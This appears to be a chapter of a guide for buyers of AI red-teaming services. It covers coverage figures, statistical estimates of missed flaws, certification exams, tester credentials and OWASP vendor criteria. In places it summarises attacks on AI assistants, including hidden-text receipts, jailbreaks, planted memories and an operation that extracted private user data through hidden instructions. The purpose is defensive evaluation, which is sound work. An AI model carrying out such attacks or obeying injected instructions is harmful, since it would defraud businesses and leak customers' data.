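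Crowds also choose what to work on. In the DEF CON exercise, the largest public one of its time, the challenge to extract a hidden credit card number drew 2,350 conversations, while one about inconsistent treatment of minority groups drew 191. A combined total would hide this gap. A buyer mainly worried about discrimination could get little relevant testing even from an exercise that large.

The same could happen to the shop. Suppose a vendor reports 10,000 attempts by 600 people. If 9,600 attempts went through the chat window and 390 of the 400 receipt attempts reused one hidden-text template, only ten receipt attempts tried anything else. The shop should ask how many attempts remain on each entry route after the vendor removes near-copies, and how many people spent at least an hour on each route. If only two people spent that long on receipts, the other 598 don't make the receipt test more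 thorough.

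## Estimating what a test has missed

Attempts and hours show how much testers did, but a buyer also needs to know how many weaknesses they missed. Vendors often give a coverage figure for this, which can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of coverage

A vendor that reports "coverage" may mean the share of items on a risk list that it tested. Wei and colleagues, for example, gave their attack software a "Coverage Score" for how many of six threat categories it activated. The vendor may also mean the share of the system's parts, such as entry routes, file types and tools, that it tested, or the share of existing weaknesses it found, which is its detection rate.

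Suppose the online shop and its vendor agree on a list of ten risks, including refund fraud and leaked addresses. Text can reach the assistant by eight routes, such as the chat window, photographed receipts, PDF receipts and order notes. The assistant has 30 weaknesses, but neither the shop nor the vendor knows that.

| Meaning of coverage | What the vendor did | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk list | Made at least one attempt at each of 10 risks | 100% |
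| Parts of the system | Sent attacks by 4 of 8 routes | 50% |
| Weaknesses found | Found 6 of 30 | 20% |

The vendor can truthfully claim "100% risk coverage" on the first page of its report even though 24 weaknesses remain, because a single prompt in the chat window is enough to count refund fraud as covered.

Similarly, a high score for variety is no evidence that the testers found most of the weaknesses. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a tool for attacking AI agents, measures how evenly confirmed weaknesses are spread across types of harm, methods of injection and sources of the injected text. Twelve findings split evenly among three types of harm score 1, while a split of ten, one and one scores 0.52. But just three findings, one of each type, also score 1.

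*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "union coverage" as the share of test prompts on which at least one variant of an attack succeeds. High union coverage indicates a vulnerable system, and it still covers only the prompts the testers chose.

The shop can judge how many weaknesses remain only from the detection rate, which nobody can calculate directly without knowing how many weaknesses exist. But testers can estimate the rate from how often they find the same weakness twice.

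### Two teams and their overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40% of the fish in the lake. Software engineers borrowed this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults a program has from the overlap between the faults that independent inspectors find.

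Suppose the shop hires two teams that work separately. Team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. Team A therefore found 6 of B's 15 flaws, or 40%. If B's flaws were neither easier nor harder for A to find than the rest, A found about 40% of all the flaws, and its 20 findings imply a total of 50:

estimated total = A's findings × B's findings ÷ shared findings = 20 × 15 ÷ 6 = 50

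Together the teams found 29 different flaws (20 + 15 − 6), so about 21 remain. This is a rough figure. If the true total is 50 and the teams are independent, chance could easily produce an overlap from 3 to 9, giving estimates of the total from 100 down to 33.

Suppose both teams start from the same public library of jailbreaks and share 12 findings. The estimate falls to 25 flaws, and the teams have found 23 different ones, so only 2 seem to remain. But the assistant is no safer than before. The teams' findings overlap more because they looked in the same places, and the shop could easily mistake that overlap for a sign that the search is nearly complete.

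The shop can partly correct for this by running a free scanner first and setting aside whatever it finds. If the scanner finds 10 of the 12 shared flaws, A has 10 flaws left and B has 5, including 2 that both found. The estimate for these harder flaws is 25, of which the teams have found 13, so about 12 remain instead of 2. An overlap of two is too small for a reliable estimate, but the shop would at least know to keep testing.

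### The chance that the next finding is new

One group of testers can also produce an estimate, provided the shop keeps its duplicates. In the earlier crowdsourcing example, 120 valid reports described 30 different flaws. Suppose the reports were divided like this:

| Times reported | Number of flaws | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 12 | 12 |
| Twice | 6 | 12 |
| Three times | 4 | 12 |
| Four times | 2 | 8 |
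| 6, 8, 10, 13, 15 and 24 times | 1 each | 76 |

The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is the number of flaws reported exactly once divided by the number of reports. Here it is 12 ÷ 120, so the next valid report has about a 10% chance of describing a new flaw. This works because if a report chosen at random had arrived last, it would have described a new flaw only if no other report mentioned that flaw, which is true of 12 of the 120 reports.

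The 10% is not the share of flaws that remain. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) separates three questions that people tend to confuse: whether the next observation will be new, how many new things a further search will find, and how many exist. In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return trip would find. The shop faces the same question when it considers a second bounty.

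The standard formula estimates how many new flaws a second search of the same length would find by taking the number of flaws reported an odd number of times and subtracting the number reported an even number of times. In the table, that is 18 − 12, so another 120 reports should reveal about six new flaws. Eriksson warns that the formula becomes too erratic to use for much longer searches.

A formula that Anne Chao published in 1984 estimates how many flaws remain undiscovered. It squares the number of flaws reported once and divides by twice the number reported twice, which here gives 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12. So the shop should expect at least 42 flaws, including the 30 it knows about. According to *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the formula to changes in prompts, the estimate tends to be low and covers only what the same search process could eventually find.

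These estimates are very uncertain when there are few reports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound for the Good-Turing estimate that holds for any mix of common and rare items. With 120 reports, the bound is 47 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true chance of a new flaw could be anywhere from zero to 57%. The error will usually be much smaller, but guaranteeing a margin of five points would take about 10,300 reports.

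### From species to software bugs

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, in which one program (a fuzzer) feeds another automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The title stands for "software testing as species discovery". In Böhme's main example, each path through the code is a species and each input is an animal the ecologist happens to catch. He ran a fuzzer for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images.

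| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Paths seen only once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

A tester who judged by the time since the last discovery would have been more inclined to stop at 12 hours than at 24, when they should have been less inclined. Six more days of fuzzing raised the estimated share only to 99.7%. The fuzzer never crashed the program. Any undiscovered crash would lie on an undiscovered path, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it finds a new path.

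Böhme adds that such claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Forecasts can also fail when a fuzzer adapts its inputs based on what has worked. Ten minutes into one run, the forecast was that the fuzzer would execute 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15. It reached 83.3% because it had adapted its inputs.

A fuzzer's inputs differ greatly from the ways people use software, so *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same calculation to defects found by beta testers. If the testers resemble future users, the share of reports describing a defect seen only once estimates the chance that a user will encounter an undiscovered one. That estimate is more useful than a count of defects to a developer deciding whether to release, because ten defects behind an obscure menu may affect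 fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

The upper bound in the paper's title holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure 27.7%. In individual samples, the estimate was below the true figure 47% of the time, so a developer relying on one test could easily have underestimated the risk. With 100 reports, the estimate was too low 11% of the time. The researchers tested the method only on invented data, and they note that it needs a record of every encounter with a bug. A list with one entry per bug would make every bug look rare.

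Their result is also about ordinary users, whereas the shop's fraudsters choose their inputs. One customer in a million might accidentally trigger a refund with an uploaded receipt, but once somebody posts the trick on a forum, every fraudster can use it.

Even in fuzzing, nobody yet knows how far to trust the estimates of total numbers. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake et al., 2025) sets out a plan for checking 12 estimation methods, but has no results. The researchers intend to generate 100 large programs in which they know exactly which code a fuzzer can reach, and check the estimates against that. On 32 real programs, they will group the same results into longer or shorter time intervals. The grouping is arbitrary, so a sound estimate shouldn't depend on it. They cite an earlier study of a related software-testing problem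 in which the estimates did depend on it and proved unreliable.

### Where red teaming breaks the assumptions

Unequal difficulty is probably the most serious problem, because it makes the estimate misleading even when the two teams are independent. Suppose the assistant has 10 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team finds about 13 flaws, and they share 8 or 9. The estimated total is about 20. The teams have found 17 or 18 between them, so only two or three flaws seem to remain, when in fact more than 30 do.

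Vendors that work separately can still miss the same flaws. *AutoPI* notes that automated attackers tend to rely on a few strategies. In one tool, two of seven strategies supplied about 80% of the examples it learned from, and OpenAI's GPT-Red narrowed to a small class of attacks when it trained against a single defender. Two vendors that use similar software will find and miss many of the same flaws, so the estimate of what they missed will be too low. If one team specialises in receipts and the other in chat, they will share very few findings even if each has found nearly all the flaws in its own area, so the estimate will be too high.

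Testers also adapt by reusing any template that works, which adds duplicates and makes the search look nearly finished. If somebody then thinks of a new route, several new flaws may turn up in a day, like the jump in Böhme's fuzzing run. First-finder prizes discourage repeat reports, so nearly every report looks new and the search looks less finished than it is.

Even honest duplicates tend to cluster. Eriksson points out that butterflies of one species gather in the same places, so each day's catch is more plausibly independent than each butterfly. The shop could likewise count how many participants found each flaw instead of how many reports mention it. If one enthusiast sent all 24 reports of the most common flaw, that flaw may be much harder to find than it looks from the table.

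The estimates also depend on how the shop defines a duplicate. If its triager decides that 8 of the 12 flaws reported once are rewordings of known ones, the estimated chance of a new flaw drops from 10% to 3.3% without any further testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) used Good-Turing methods to estimate how much of real life a set of training data barely covered. The estimated gap grew when recordings from wearable sensors were divided into 78 categories instead of 14. Merging categories can only shrink the gap, so a vendor can make its search look more complete by counting loosely similar findings as duplicates.

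Finally, the target may change between tests. Say there are 50 flaws and the shop repairs ten of team A's 20 before team B begins. If B finds 30% of the remaining 40 flaws, it finds 12, including 3 of A's 10 unrepaired ones. The estimate rises to 20 × 12 ÷ 3 = 80, although only 40 flaws remain.

### Applications to language models

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate from the findings of two AI red teams. The closest work on AI systems is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026), which uses Good-Turing reasoning to put an upper limit on the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. A developer can check the limit after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. Doing this with an ordinary confidence limit would make the result look better than it is.

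The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Using an AI judge and having only some of its verdicts checked cut the number of checked labels to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

Those sessions came from ordinary use, not from people trying to break the agents. The method lets testers try some tasks more often than users do, but only if they know how much more often. The shop can't calculate that ratio for fraud because it doesn't know how often fraudsters will attempt each trick. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their limit ignores severity, so a failure that wipes out a database counts the same as a trivial one.

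Other studies answer narrower questions. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) estimates the chance of a first successful jailbreak after a given number of strategies. This shows how quickly an attacker might succeed, but not how many other ways in exist. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that three published lists of language-model errors give only the final number of categories. It suggests taking smaller samples of the failures and plotting the number of categories against sample size. The shop could ask its vendor for the same curve. If the second half of the reports added as many new flaws as the first half, the search was unfinished.

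None of these methods helps with a clean report, because it contains no overlapping findings and no flaws that were reported only once. Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result should change a buyer's mind in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose a system is either risky, producing harm on one prompt in 1,000, or acceptable, producing it on one in 2,000. If the buyer initially sees a 50% chance that the system is risky, a clean result on 520 prompts lowers that only to about 44%.

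A clean result from a skilled campaign can prove much more, as with the thorough vendor earlier, but only if the campaign rarely succeeds against acceptable systems. In Kaur's illustration, a clean result proves nothing if the campaign succeeds against 90% of both risky and acceptable systems. Kaur, who works for the research arm of a security vendor, chose these rates as an illustration, so they don't measure any real team's performance.

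### When a second vendor is worth the price

A second vendor helps estimate how many flaws remain and also finds new ones, which are easier to value than the estimate. In the first overlap example, team B found 9 flaws that team A had missed, which works out at about £7,200 each for a £65,000 engagement. When both teams used the same library, B added only 3, at about £21,700 each.

For a company worried about one serious flaw, whether a second engagement is worth its price depends on what an attack would cost. In the earlier example, a clean report from a thorough vendor left a 29% chance that such a flaw was still there. A second thorough vendor that searches independently has a 90% chance of finding the flaw if it exists, so the buyer has a 26% chance of finding and removing it. If attackers exploit one in ten remaining flaws within a year, the second engagement has about a 2.6% chance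 of preventing an attack in that time, so it pays for itself within a year only if an attack would cost at least £2.5 million or so. If the second vendor has similar blind spots and would find the missed flaw only 30% of the time, that figure rises to about £7.6 million.

A shop whose assistant can refund £200 at a time would probably do better to put a hard limit on refunds in its payment software than to hire a second vendor. A hospital, or a bank whose assistant moves customers' savings, could easily justify hiring one.

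Which vendors a buyer hires matters more than how many. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a theoretical study, considers organisations that learn of weaknesses from automated tests, human teams and real incidents, each with its own blind spots. It shows that even a flaw that becomes harder to find each round will eventually be repaired, as long as its chance of repair doesn't shrink too fast. But if a vendor's methods can't find a flaw, that chance is zero every round, and hiring the same vendor again won't help. A buyer whose first vendor mostly ran software should therefore look for a second that tests by hand or has a specialist in the buyer's business.

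Splitting one budget between two teams is a cheaper option. Each team has less time, and the buyer pays for set-up twice, but people who search separately often find different things, as the ten professionals on the university network did. The teams need identical copies of the system and the same scope and dates, and they must not see each other's findings. Each should list its tools and attack libraries. Someone outside both teams should then match the findings, using a rule for duplicates that everyone agreed on beforehand.

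The estimate of remaining flaws comes out too low when teams share tools, when some flaws are harder to find than others, or when similar findings are merged too readily. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep testing, unless the teams tested different areas or versions. A low estimate is a much weaker reason to stop, and the buyer can check it more directly with planted flaws.

A buyer who is still unsure can hire the second vendor for one week to test the part of the system where a failure would do the most damage. If the second vendor finds serious flaws that the first missed, the buyer has reason to pay for the full engagement.

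## Signals of tester expertise

Two vendors with the same tools and budget can do very different work because much depends on the testers they assign. A buyer who can't watch the testers work has to judge them by signals such as certificates, competition results and published research.

### When a credential is informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why employers might pay more for a qualification that taught nothing useful. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Reaching education level y costs the weaker workers y and the stronger ones half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a set level and 1 to everyone else. If that level is between 1 and 2, reaching it costs weaker workers more than the extra pay and stronger workers less. Only the stronger workers will then get the qualification.

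The same reasoning applies to a red-teaming exam. Suppose a strong tester has an 80% chance of passing on each attempt, a weak one has a 20% chance, and the certificate brings in £5,000 of extra income. An attempt is then worth £4,000 on average to the strong tester and £1,000 to the weak one, so if it costs £1,500 in fees and preparation, only the strong tester should try. If it costs £300, both should keep trying until they pass, and buyers will eventually be unable to use the certificate to tell them apart.

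Retakes weaken the signal even if candidates stop after two attempts. With one attempt, a strong tester is four times as likely as a weak one to pass. With two, their chances of passing are 96% and 36%, so the strong tester is only 2.7 times as likely to hold the certificate.

### The skills the work needs

Even a difficult exam is a poor signal of expertise if it tests the wrong skill. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which Microsoft's red team needed several skills. The testers first used prompts in a language that is rare in training data, which revealed the names of a product's internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the system write a script that ran those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand, but they also had to understand how the parts of the system worked together.

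Other operations had little to do with computer security. Testers played users who had lost someone or were thinking of harming themselves, to see how a chatbot treated people in distress. Microsoft is working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for such tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues also want testers from different cultures, since people disagree about what is harmful. They want testers to have the emotional intelligence to judge how a reply might affect its reader.

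Research has found that simple techniques often work as well as attacks that require calculations inside the model. A tester who has published research on these calculation-based attacks may be excellent at them but not know how to attack, for example, an online shop's refund process.

### Two certification exams

OffSec (2026), a security training company, offers a course and exam for its OffSec AI Red Teamer (OSAI) certificate. The syllabus covers AI agents, systems that retrieve documents, the tools connected to models, and the servers and suppliers behind them. The *AI-300* course page lists a starting price of $1,749 and 50 to 100 hours of material.

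In the exam, candidates have 24 hours under supervision to break into a simulated company network, then another 24 to submit a report. OffSec publishes the points for each type of target, and only one combination of targets adds up to 100.

| Target | Number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused machines in the two attack routes | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Conventional machines in the two attack routes | 2 | 10 | 20 |
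| Separate AI-focused machine | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Server that controls the network's accounts | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Machines with no deliberate weakness | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The pass mark is 75 points. Everything other than the five AI-focused machines is worth 25 points in total, so candidates must break into at least four of those machines to pass. They must also document each attack in enough detail that a competent reader could repeat it by copying and pasting, which is close to what a buyer needs from a finding. OffSec may award no points for a poorly documented attack.

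The exam is open book, and OffSec strongly encourages candidates to use AI throughout. This is realistic, since testers use AI at work, but it could make the certificate a weaker sign of a tester's own skill. If an AI agent can do most of the exam, a weak tester with a good agent may pass almost as easily as a strong one.

Candidates also know that most of the machines have a weakness and that OffSec has decided what counts as success. In a real engagement, the tester has to come up with the possible harms and decide when to stop looking. None of the syllabus's 11 modules is about judging harmful text or working in a specialist field such as medicine. The certificate is therefore much better evidence for the shop, whose assistant reads files and moves money, than for a hospital worried about dangerous advice.

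The exam described in EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* (2026) is shorter, with 70 multiple-choice and practical questions to answer in six hours. Candidates need three years' experience in cybersecurity. The five-day course has ten modules, which cover attacks on models, training data and agents, as well as defence and investigating incidents.

EC-Council marks the exam by adding up the points and comparing the total with a pass mark of 70% to 80%, which experts set for each version based on its difficulty. The brochure doesn't give the number of practical questions. If every question counted equally and at least 49 were multiple-choice, a candidate could pass some versions without completing any practical tasks. This matters to a buyer because multiple-choice questions can show that someone knows what a prompt injection is, but not that they can carry one out.

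Two other certificates show how much the exams vary. The HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (COAE) exam is a seven-day practical assessment of a simulated company, according to Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026). Candidates must also write a professional-standard report, according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*. The AI Red Teaming Professional (AIRTP+) exam gives candidates 24 hours to answer 40 questions and complete two live challenges, with notes allowed, according to Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification*. The exam alone costs $299.

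### Checking a certificate

A buyer should check a certificate with its issuer instead of relying on a badge in a proposal. Anyone can verify a Hack The Box certificate on the company's website with the holder's full name and certificate number, according to Diablo's help page *Academy Certifications*. The buyer should also check the certificate's date, because attacks change quickly and some certificates expire. Learn Prompting lists its AIRTP+ certificate as valid for two years on one page and one year on another.

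Issuers have a reason to exaggerate what their certificates prove. Learn Prompting promises on a sales page that the AIRTP+ badge will show recruiters the holder is in "the top 1%" of AI red-teaming experts, but its *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)* claims only that the holder passed the company's assessment, which is all a buyer should assume. EC-Council calls its certificate the "only credential built for offensive AI security work with outcomes you can demonstrate", although OffSec and Hack The Box also make candidates demonstrate attacks.

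Certification titles are an even less reliable sign of expertise than advertisements. *Certified AI Penetration Tester*, an entry in the training catalogue of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a red-team course that has no prerequisites and is offered by the training company Tonex. The final assessment might still be hard, but a buyer can't judge its difficulty from the word "certified".

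### What predicts success

None of these four issuers offers evidence in its exam descriptions or advertising that certificate holders find more flaws, or more serious ones, than other testers. The closest evidence from AI red teaming is about testers' experience, and it is weak.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports an experiment in which 92 people tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a convincing fake news story. Half had rated their knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below out of 10, and half at 6 or above. The self-rated experts generally got more detailed stories and succeeded more often, while some novices got only refusals. Most novices started by asking directly for the story, which never worked.

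But the novices' prompts were more varied. Most experts imitated published jailbreaks and reused their keywords, whereas novices invented a new approach that presented the request as a way of protecting people. Everyone who tried this approach succeeded at least once. A buyer might therefore want an expert to find weaknesses quickly and a newcomer to try something the expert wouldn't. The study is old, though, it covers a single easy task, and nobody checked the participants' ratings of themselves.

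Sharma and colleagues explain that applicants to Anthropic's bounty also reported their own experience, describing themselves as newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bounty hunters, and that most of those invited claimed some experience. A vendor that calls its testers experienced because they described themselves that way has only their word as evidence.

Research on conventional security gives mixed evidence that expertise improves performance. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues asked 73 people to rate the severity of 30 software flaws in 90 minutes, and compared the ratings with official ones. Students with security training did better than students without it, but 19 professionals had no clear advantage over the trained students. The paper also cites an experiment in which people with more years in security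 found fewer flaws in code. These results don't show that experience makes testers worse, since the first study tested only the rating of flaws and the professionals may have differed from the students in other ways. But they give buyers little reason to pay much extra for years of service alone.

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019) studied a contest in which teams wrote programs and attacked each other's. Teams with more coding experience tended to score higher as attackers, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Teams that used advanced analysis techniques gained no meaningful advantage, perhaps because most of the security flaws were design mistakes that such techniques aren't meant to find.

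Penetration testers interviewed for *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) credited their intuition to earlier tests, hacking competitions, work in the same industry, and time spent as software developers. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) cites interviews by Votipka and colleagues that suggest a team finds more vulnerabilities when its members have different kinds of experience. Although this evidence is opinion rather than measurement, it gives the shop a reason to prefer someone who has built or tested a refund system over someone with one more certificate.

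None of these studies followed certificate holders, competition winners or bounty hunters into later paid work. A buyer who gives extra marks for certificates, competition wins or bounties is assuming that they predict how well a tester will do on a new client's system.

### Competition results

A high rank in a red-teaming contest shows that a tester beat the other entrants on that contest's targets, under its scoring rules. The buyer can check the rank on the organiser's leaderboard and ask what earned points. If the contest rewarded total successes, a high rank may only show that the tester reused one good attack template many times.

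The more red-teaming contests someone enters, the more likely they are to place high in one by luck. If 500 equally skilled people enter each contest, someone who enters 20 contests has about a one-in-three chance of finishing in the top ten at least once. A vendor that advertises a tester's best rank should therefore also list the other contests that tester entered.

A team's competition result can be presented as one person's. On its course page, Learn Prompting introduces a guest instructor as "Winner of HackAPrompt 1.0", then explains that the instructor was part of the winning team. A buyer would need to ask what that person contributed, especially if the other team members work elsewhere.

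Some vendors quote their testers' past attack success rates. Feffer and colleagues changed an attacking model's success rate just by rewording its brief, so a tester's high rate may partly reflect how the instructions were written.

### Credited reports and published research

When a company publicly thanks a tester for reporting a flaw, it has usually confirmed that the flaw was real. The buyer can look for the tester's name in the company's security notices and read how serious the flaw was. Such credit is harder to fake than a claim in a biography, and it shows that the tester can find a problem in a working product and explain it.

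Vulnerability totals are much less useful. The biography of another Learn Prompting instructor mentions more than 1,000 vulnerabilities submitted through two bounty platforms. That figure counts submissions rather than accepted reports, and the biography doesn't separate AI weaknesses from ordinary software bugs. In the earlier crowdsourcing example, 400 submissions contained only 30 different flaws. A buyer would learn more by asking for the tester's three most serious credited reports.

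A short list of public credits may also be misleading, because testers who work for paying clients often have to keep their findings confidential. Someone with no credits may have spent five years writing excellent private reports.

Published research can show that its authors understand a method well enough to explain it for others to examine. A buyer can read the paper, but the author list rarely shows who carried out the attacks. Learn Prompting advertises that it co-wrote *The Attacker Moves Second*, which had 14 authors, two of them from HackAPrompt, the competition it runs. On such a paper, some authors build software and others organise the human testers. If a vendor cites a paper, the buyer should ask whether one of its authors will work on the buyer's assistant and what that author contributed to the paper.

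### Client references

A previous client can say whether the testers were punctual, whether their findings were real and whether the people named in the proposal turned up, but it usually doesn't know what the testers missed. In the earlier example of the thorough and superficial vendors, more than 90% of each vendor's clients with clean reports went a year without an attack. If a buyer thinks the two types are equally likely, hearing from one randomly chosen client who got a clean report and had no attack that year raises the chance that the vendor is thorough from 50% to 51%.

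Vendors can pick their most satisfied clients as references, so the buyer could instead ask for the last five clients with similar systems, and ask each whether anyone later found a flaw that the vendor should have caught. The buyer should also check that each reference describes the service being sold. For example, Learn Prompting notes that most of the reviews on its course page come from live classes, while the current course consists of recordings.

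### Professional qualifications

Some tests need a doctor, a biologist or a lawyer. Feffer and colleagues found that the requirements for testers in red-teaming exercises ranged from none stated to a professional licence. A doctor may notice what other testers and AI judges miss, such as a fatal dose recommended in a calm, well-written answer.

A buyer can confirm a doctor's medical knowledge by checking their licence on a public register, but the licence doesn't show whether the doctor is skilled at attacking AI systems. Even an excellent doctor might give up after a chatbot's first refusal. A red-teamer who can get past that refusal might not recognise that the answer is dangerous, so the two need to work together.

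Vendors can exaggerate their specialists' expertise by being vague about the field or the amount of work. A doctorate in plant ecology is a biology qualification, but it doesn't prepare someone to judge instructions for growing a dangerous virus. "Reviewed by a doctor" could mean that a doctor read ten of 600 replies. The contract should state the speciality and which replies the specialist will read, and the log should show who judged each reply.

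### The people who do the work

All these signals belong to individuals, but the buyer usually signs a contract with a firm. Even if the firm has a good reputation or holds accreditation, its best tester may be busy with another client. Suppose the shop chooses a vendor because of a well-known lead tester and later gets this breakdown of hours:

| Role | Proposed hours | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
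| Lead tester | 80 | 12 |
| Second named tester | 80 | 40 |
| Junior testers | 40 | 148 |
| Project manager | 20 | 20 |

Both columns add up to 220 hours, so an invoice showing only the total would look correct. If the lead tester costs the vendor £100 an hour, the second tester £70 and the juniors £30, the change saves the vendor £6,360. The shop chose the vendor for someone who barely took part, though the juniors might have done good work.

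The shop can prevent this by naming the testers in the contract and setting minimum hours for each, divided between attacking, judging replies and writing the report. Without that division, the lead tester could spend all 80 hours editing. The shop can also give each tester a separate account on the test system and compare the logs with the timesheets. Testers could still get around this check by deliberately sharing passwords.

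Testers fall ill and change jobs, so the contract also needs a substitution clause. The shop could require a replacement who has tested systems that move money, because a promise to provide someone "of equivalent experience" is too vague to enforce. It could also keep the right to refuse the person, delay the work or pay less. The vendor should pay for the time a replacement spends learning the system. Under strict terms, a small firm that must keep two people free for one client will probably charge more.

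Subcontracting can make a vendor's credentials a worse guide to the testers' expertise, since the vendor may do none of the testing itself. The shop should know every subcontractor's name, approve each one before they get access, and hold them to the same rules on confidentiality and logs. A complete ban would often be a mistake, because a small vendor may need to hire a freelance doctor or Khmer speaker for two days, and that freelancer may be the most useful person on the team.

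### Testers without credentials

Many good testers taught themselves and have never taken an exam. Students taking their first security course can find real flaws too. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021) reports that student teams, mostly with little or no security experience, found 191 different vulnerabilities, though some of their reports were false. The students had some teaching and attacked conventional software, so the result doesn't show how an untrained person would do against an AI system.

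The objection is strongest against buyers who require a certificate. Suppose 20% of strong testers and 5% of weak ones hold it, and a buyer initially thinks a tester is equally likely to be strong or weak. A tester with the certificate has an 80% chance of being strong. A tester without it still has a 46% chance, so lacking the certificate is barely evidence against them. A buyer who rejects everyone without it turns away four-fifths of the strong testers.

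A lack of credentials isn't evidence of talent, and success among Crucible's self-selected users was very uneven. Skill clearly matters, since expert guidance raised the average success rate against every model in Timm and colleagues' test of public techniques. But a buyer can't tell from a certificate whether a tester has the judgment behind that guidance.

The shop can look for that judgment by asking each proposed tester to spend an hour explaining one past attack, including the failed attempts and the reason for each change. If client work is confidential, the tester can use a competition entry or a practice target. The shop may need an independent specialist to ask the questions, because a fluent speaker can impress someone who doesn't know the subject. A strong tester needs little preparation for this, with or without a certificate, while a weak one would first have to learn much of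 the job.

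## Published criteria and accreditation for AI testers

Interviewing testers about their past attacks takes a specialist, and many buyers don't have one. Published criteria give these buyers a list of questions to ask. With accreditation, an outside body asks the questions for them and formally recognises the firms that meet its requirements. OWASP published criteria for choosing AI red-teaming vendors in February 2026. In August 2026, CREST, an international non-profit that accredits security-testing firms, opened an accreditation for firms that test AI systems.

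### OWASP's signs of strong and weak vendors

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) is a practical guide that buyers apply themselves. OWASP's GenAI Security Project did not develop it as a scheme for auditing vendors, so a vendor that claims to meet the criteria has assessed itself.

According to Help Net Security, the guide opens with a short screening list for people who have to choose a vendor quickly. The table's first column lists the signs of a strong vendor. The other two columns suggest how a weak vendor could imitate each sign and what a buyer could ask for in response.

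| Sign of a strong vendor | How a weak vendor could imitate it | What the buyer could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn tests that others can reproduce | Demonstrate one rehearsed conversation | A past attack to rerun on a practice system |
| Tailored tests that produce new findings | Reword a stock jailbreak | The failed attempts that led to the finding |
| Reports that link technical failures to business impact | Add a standard paragraph about lost revenue | The sum at risk, and how the tester worked it out |
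| People verify the most serious findings | Put a manager's name on the report | A record of who repeated each attack, and when |
| Tests of systems that keep information between sessions | Mention memory in the proposal | A test that plants text in one session and checks a later one |

Warning signs include passing off stock attacks as original, making vague promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and examining only what a model writes. A vendor that read only the replies from the online shop's assistant would never check the payments.

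Weak vendors can also learn from published criteria what to say. A firm can delete "complete coverage" from its website without changing how it tests. Buyers should therefore give more weight to criteria that take work to satisfy. Help Net Security mentions logs detailed enough to replay an attack step by step, and a safe environment for trying destructive actions. A vendor that has never tested an assistant with access to payments will struggle to produce either for a sales meeting.

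The guide also covers how vendors handle a client's data. Buyers should ask how long the vendor keeps prompts and replies, who can see them, and whether they are passed to the company that provides the vendor's AI tools. The shop's test logs could contain customers' addresses and a working method of stealing refunds, so data handling matters even though it doesn't make the vendor better at finding flaws.

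### Simple systems, agents and their metrics

OWASP has separate criteria for simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that search company documents, and for advanced systems that take actions. Advanced systems include those built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, and groups of agents that pass work to one another. The table gives examples from Help Net Security's summary.

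| Type of system | What the vendor should test | What it should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Long hostile conversations, false personas, repeated attempts | Jailbreak success rate, how often attacks get past filters, how often the system invents facts, severity of leaks |
| Assistant that retrieves documents | Attacks that interfere with which documents it finds and uses | How reliably it retrieves documents while under attack |
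| Agent with tools or memory | Altered tool requests, planted memories, ordinary users who reach an administrator's tools | How often it uses a tool wrongly or unsafely, and the share of MCP capabilities tested for misuse |
| Several agents working together | Attacks on the messages between agents | How often one compromised agent affects another |

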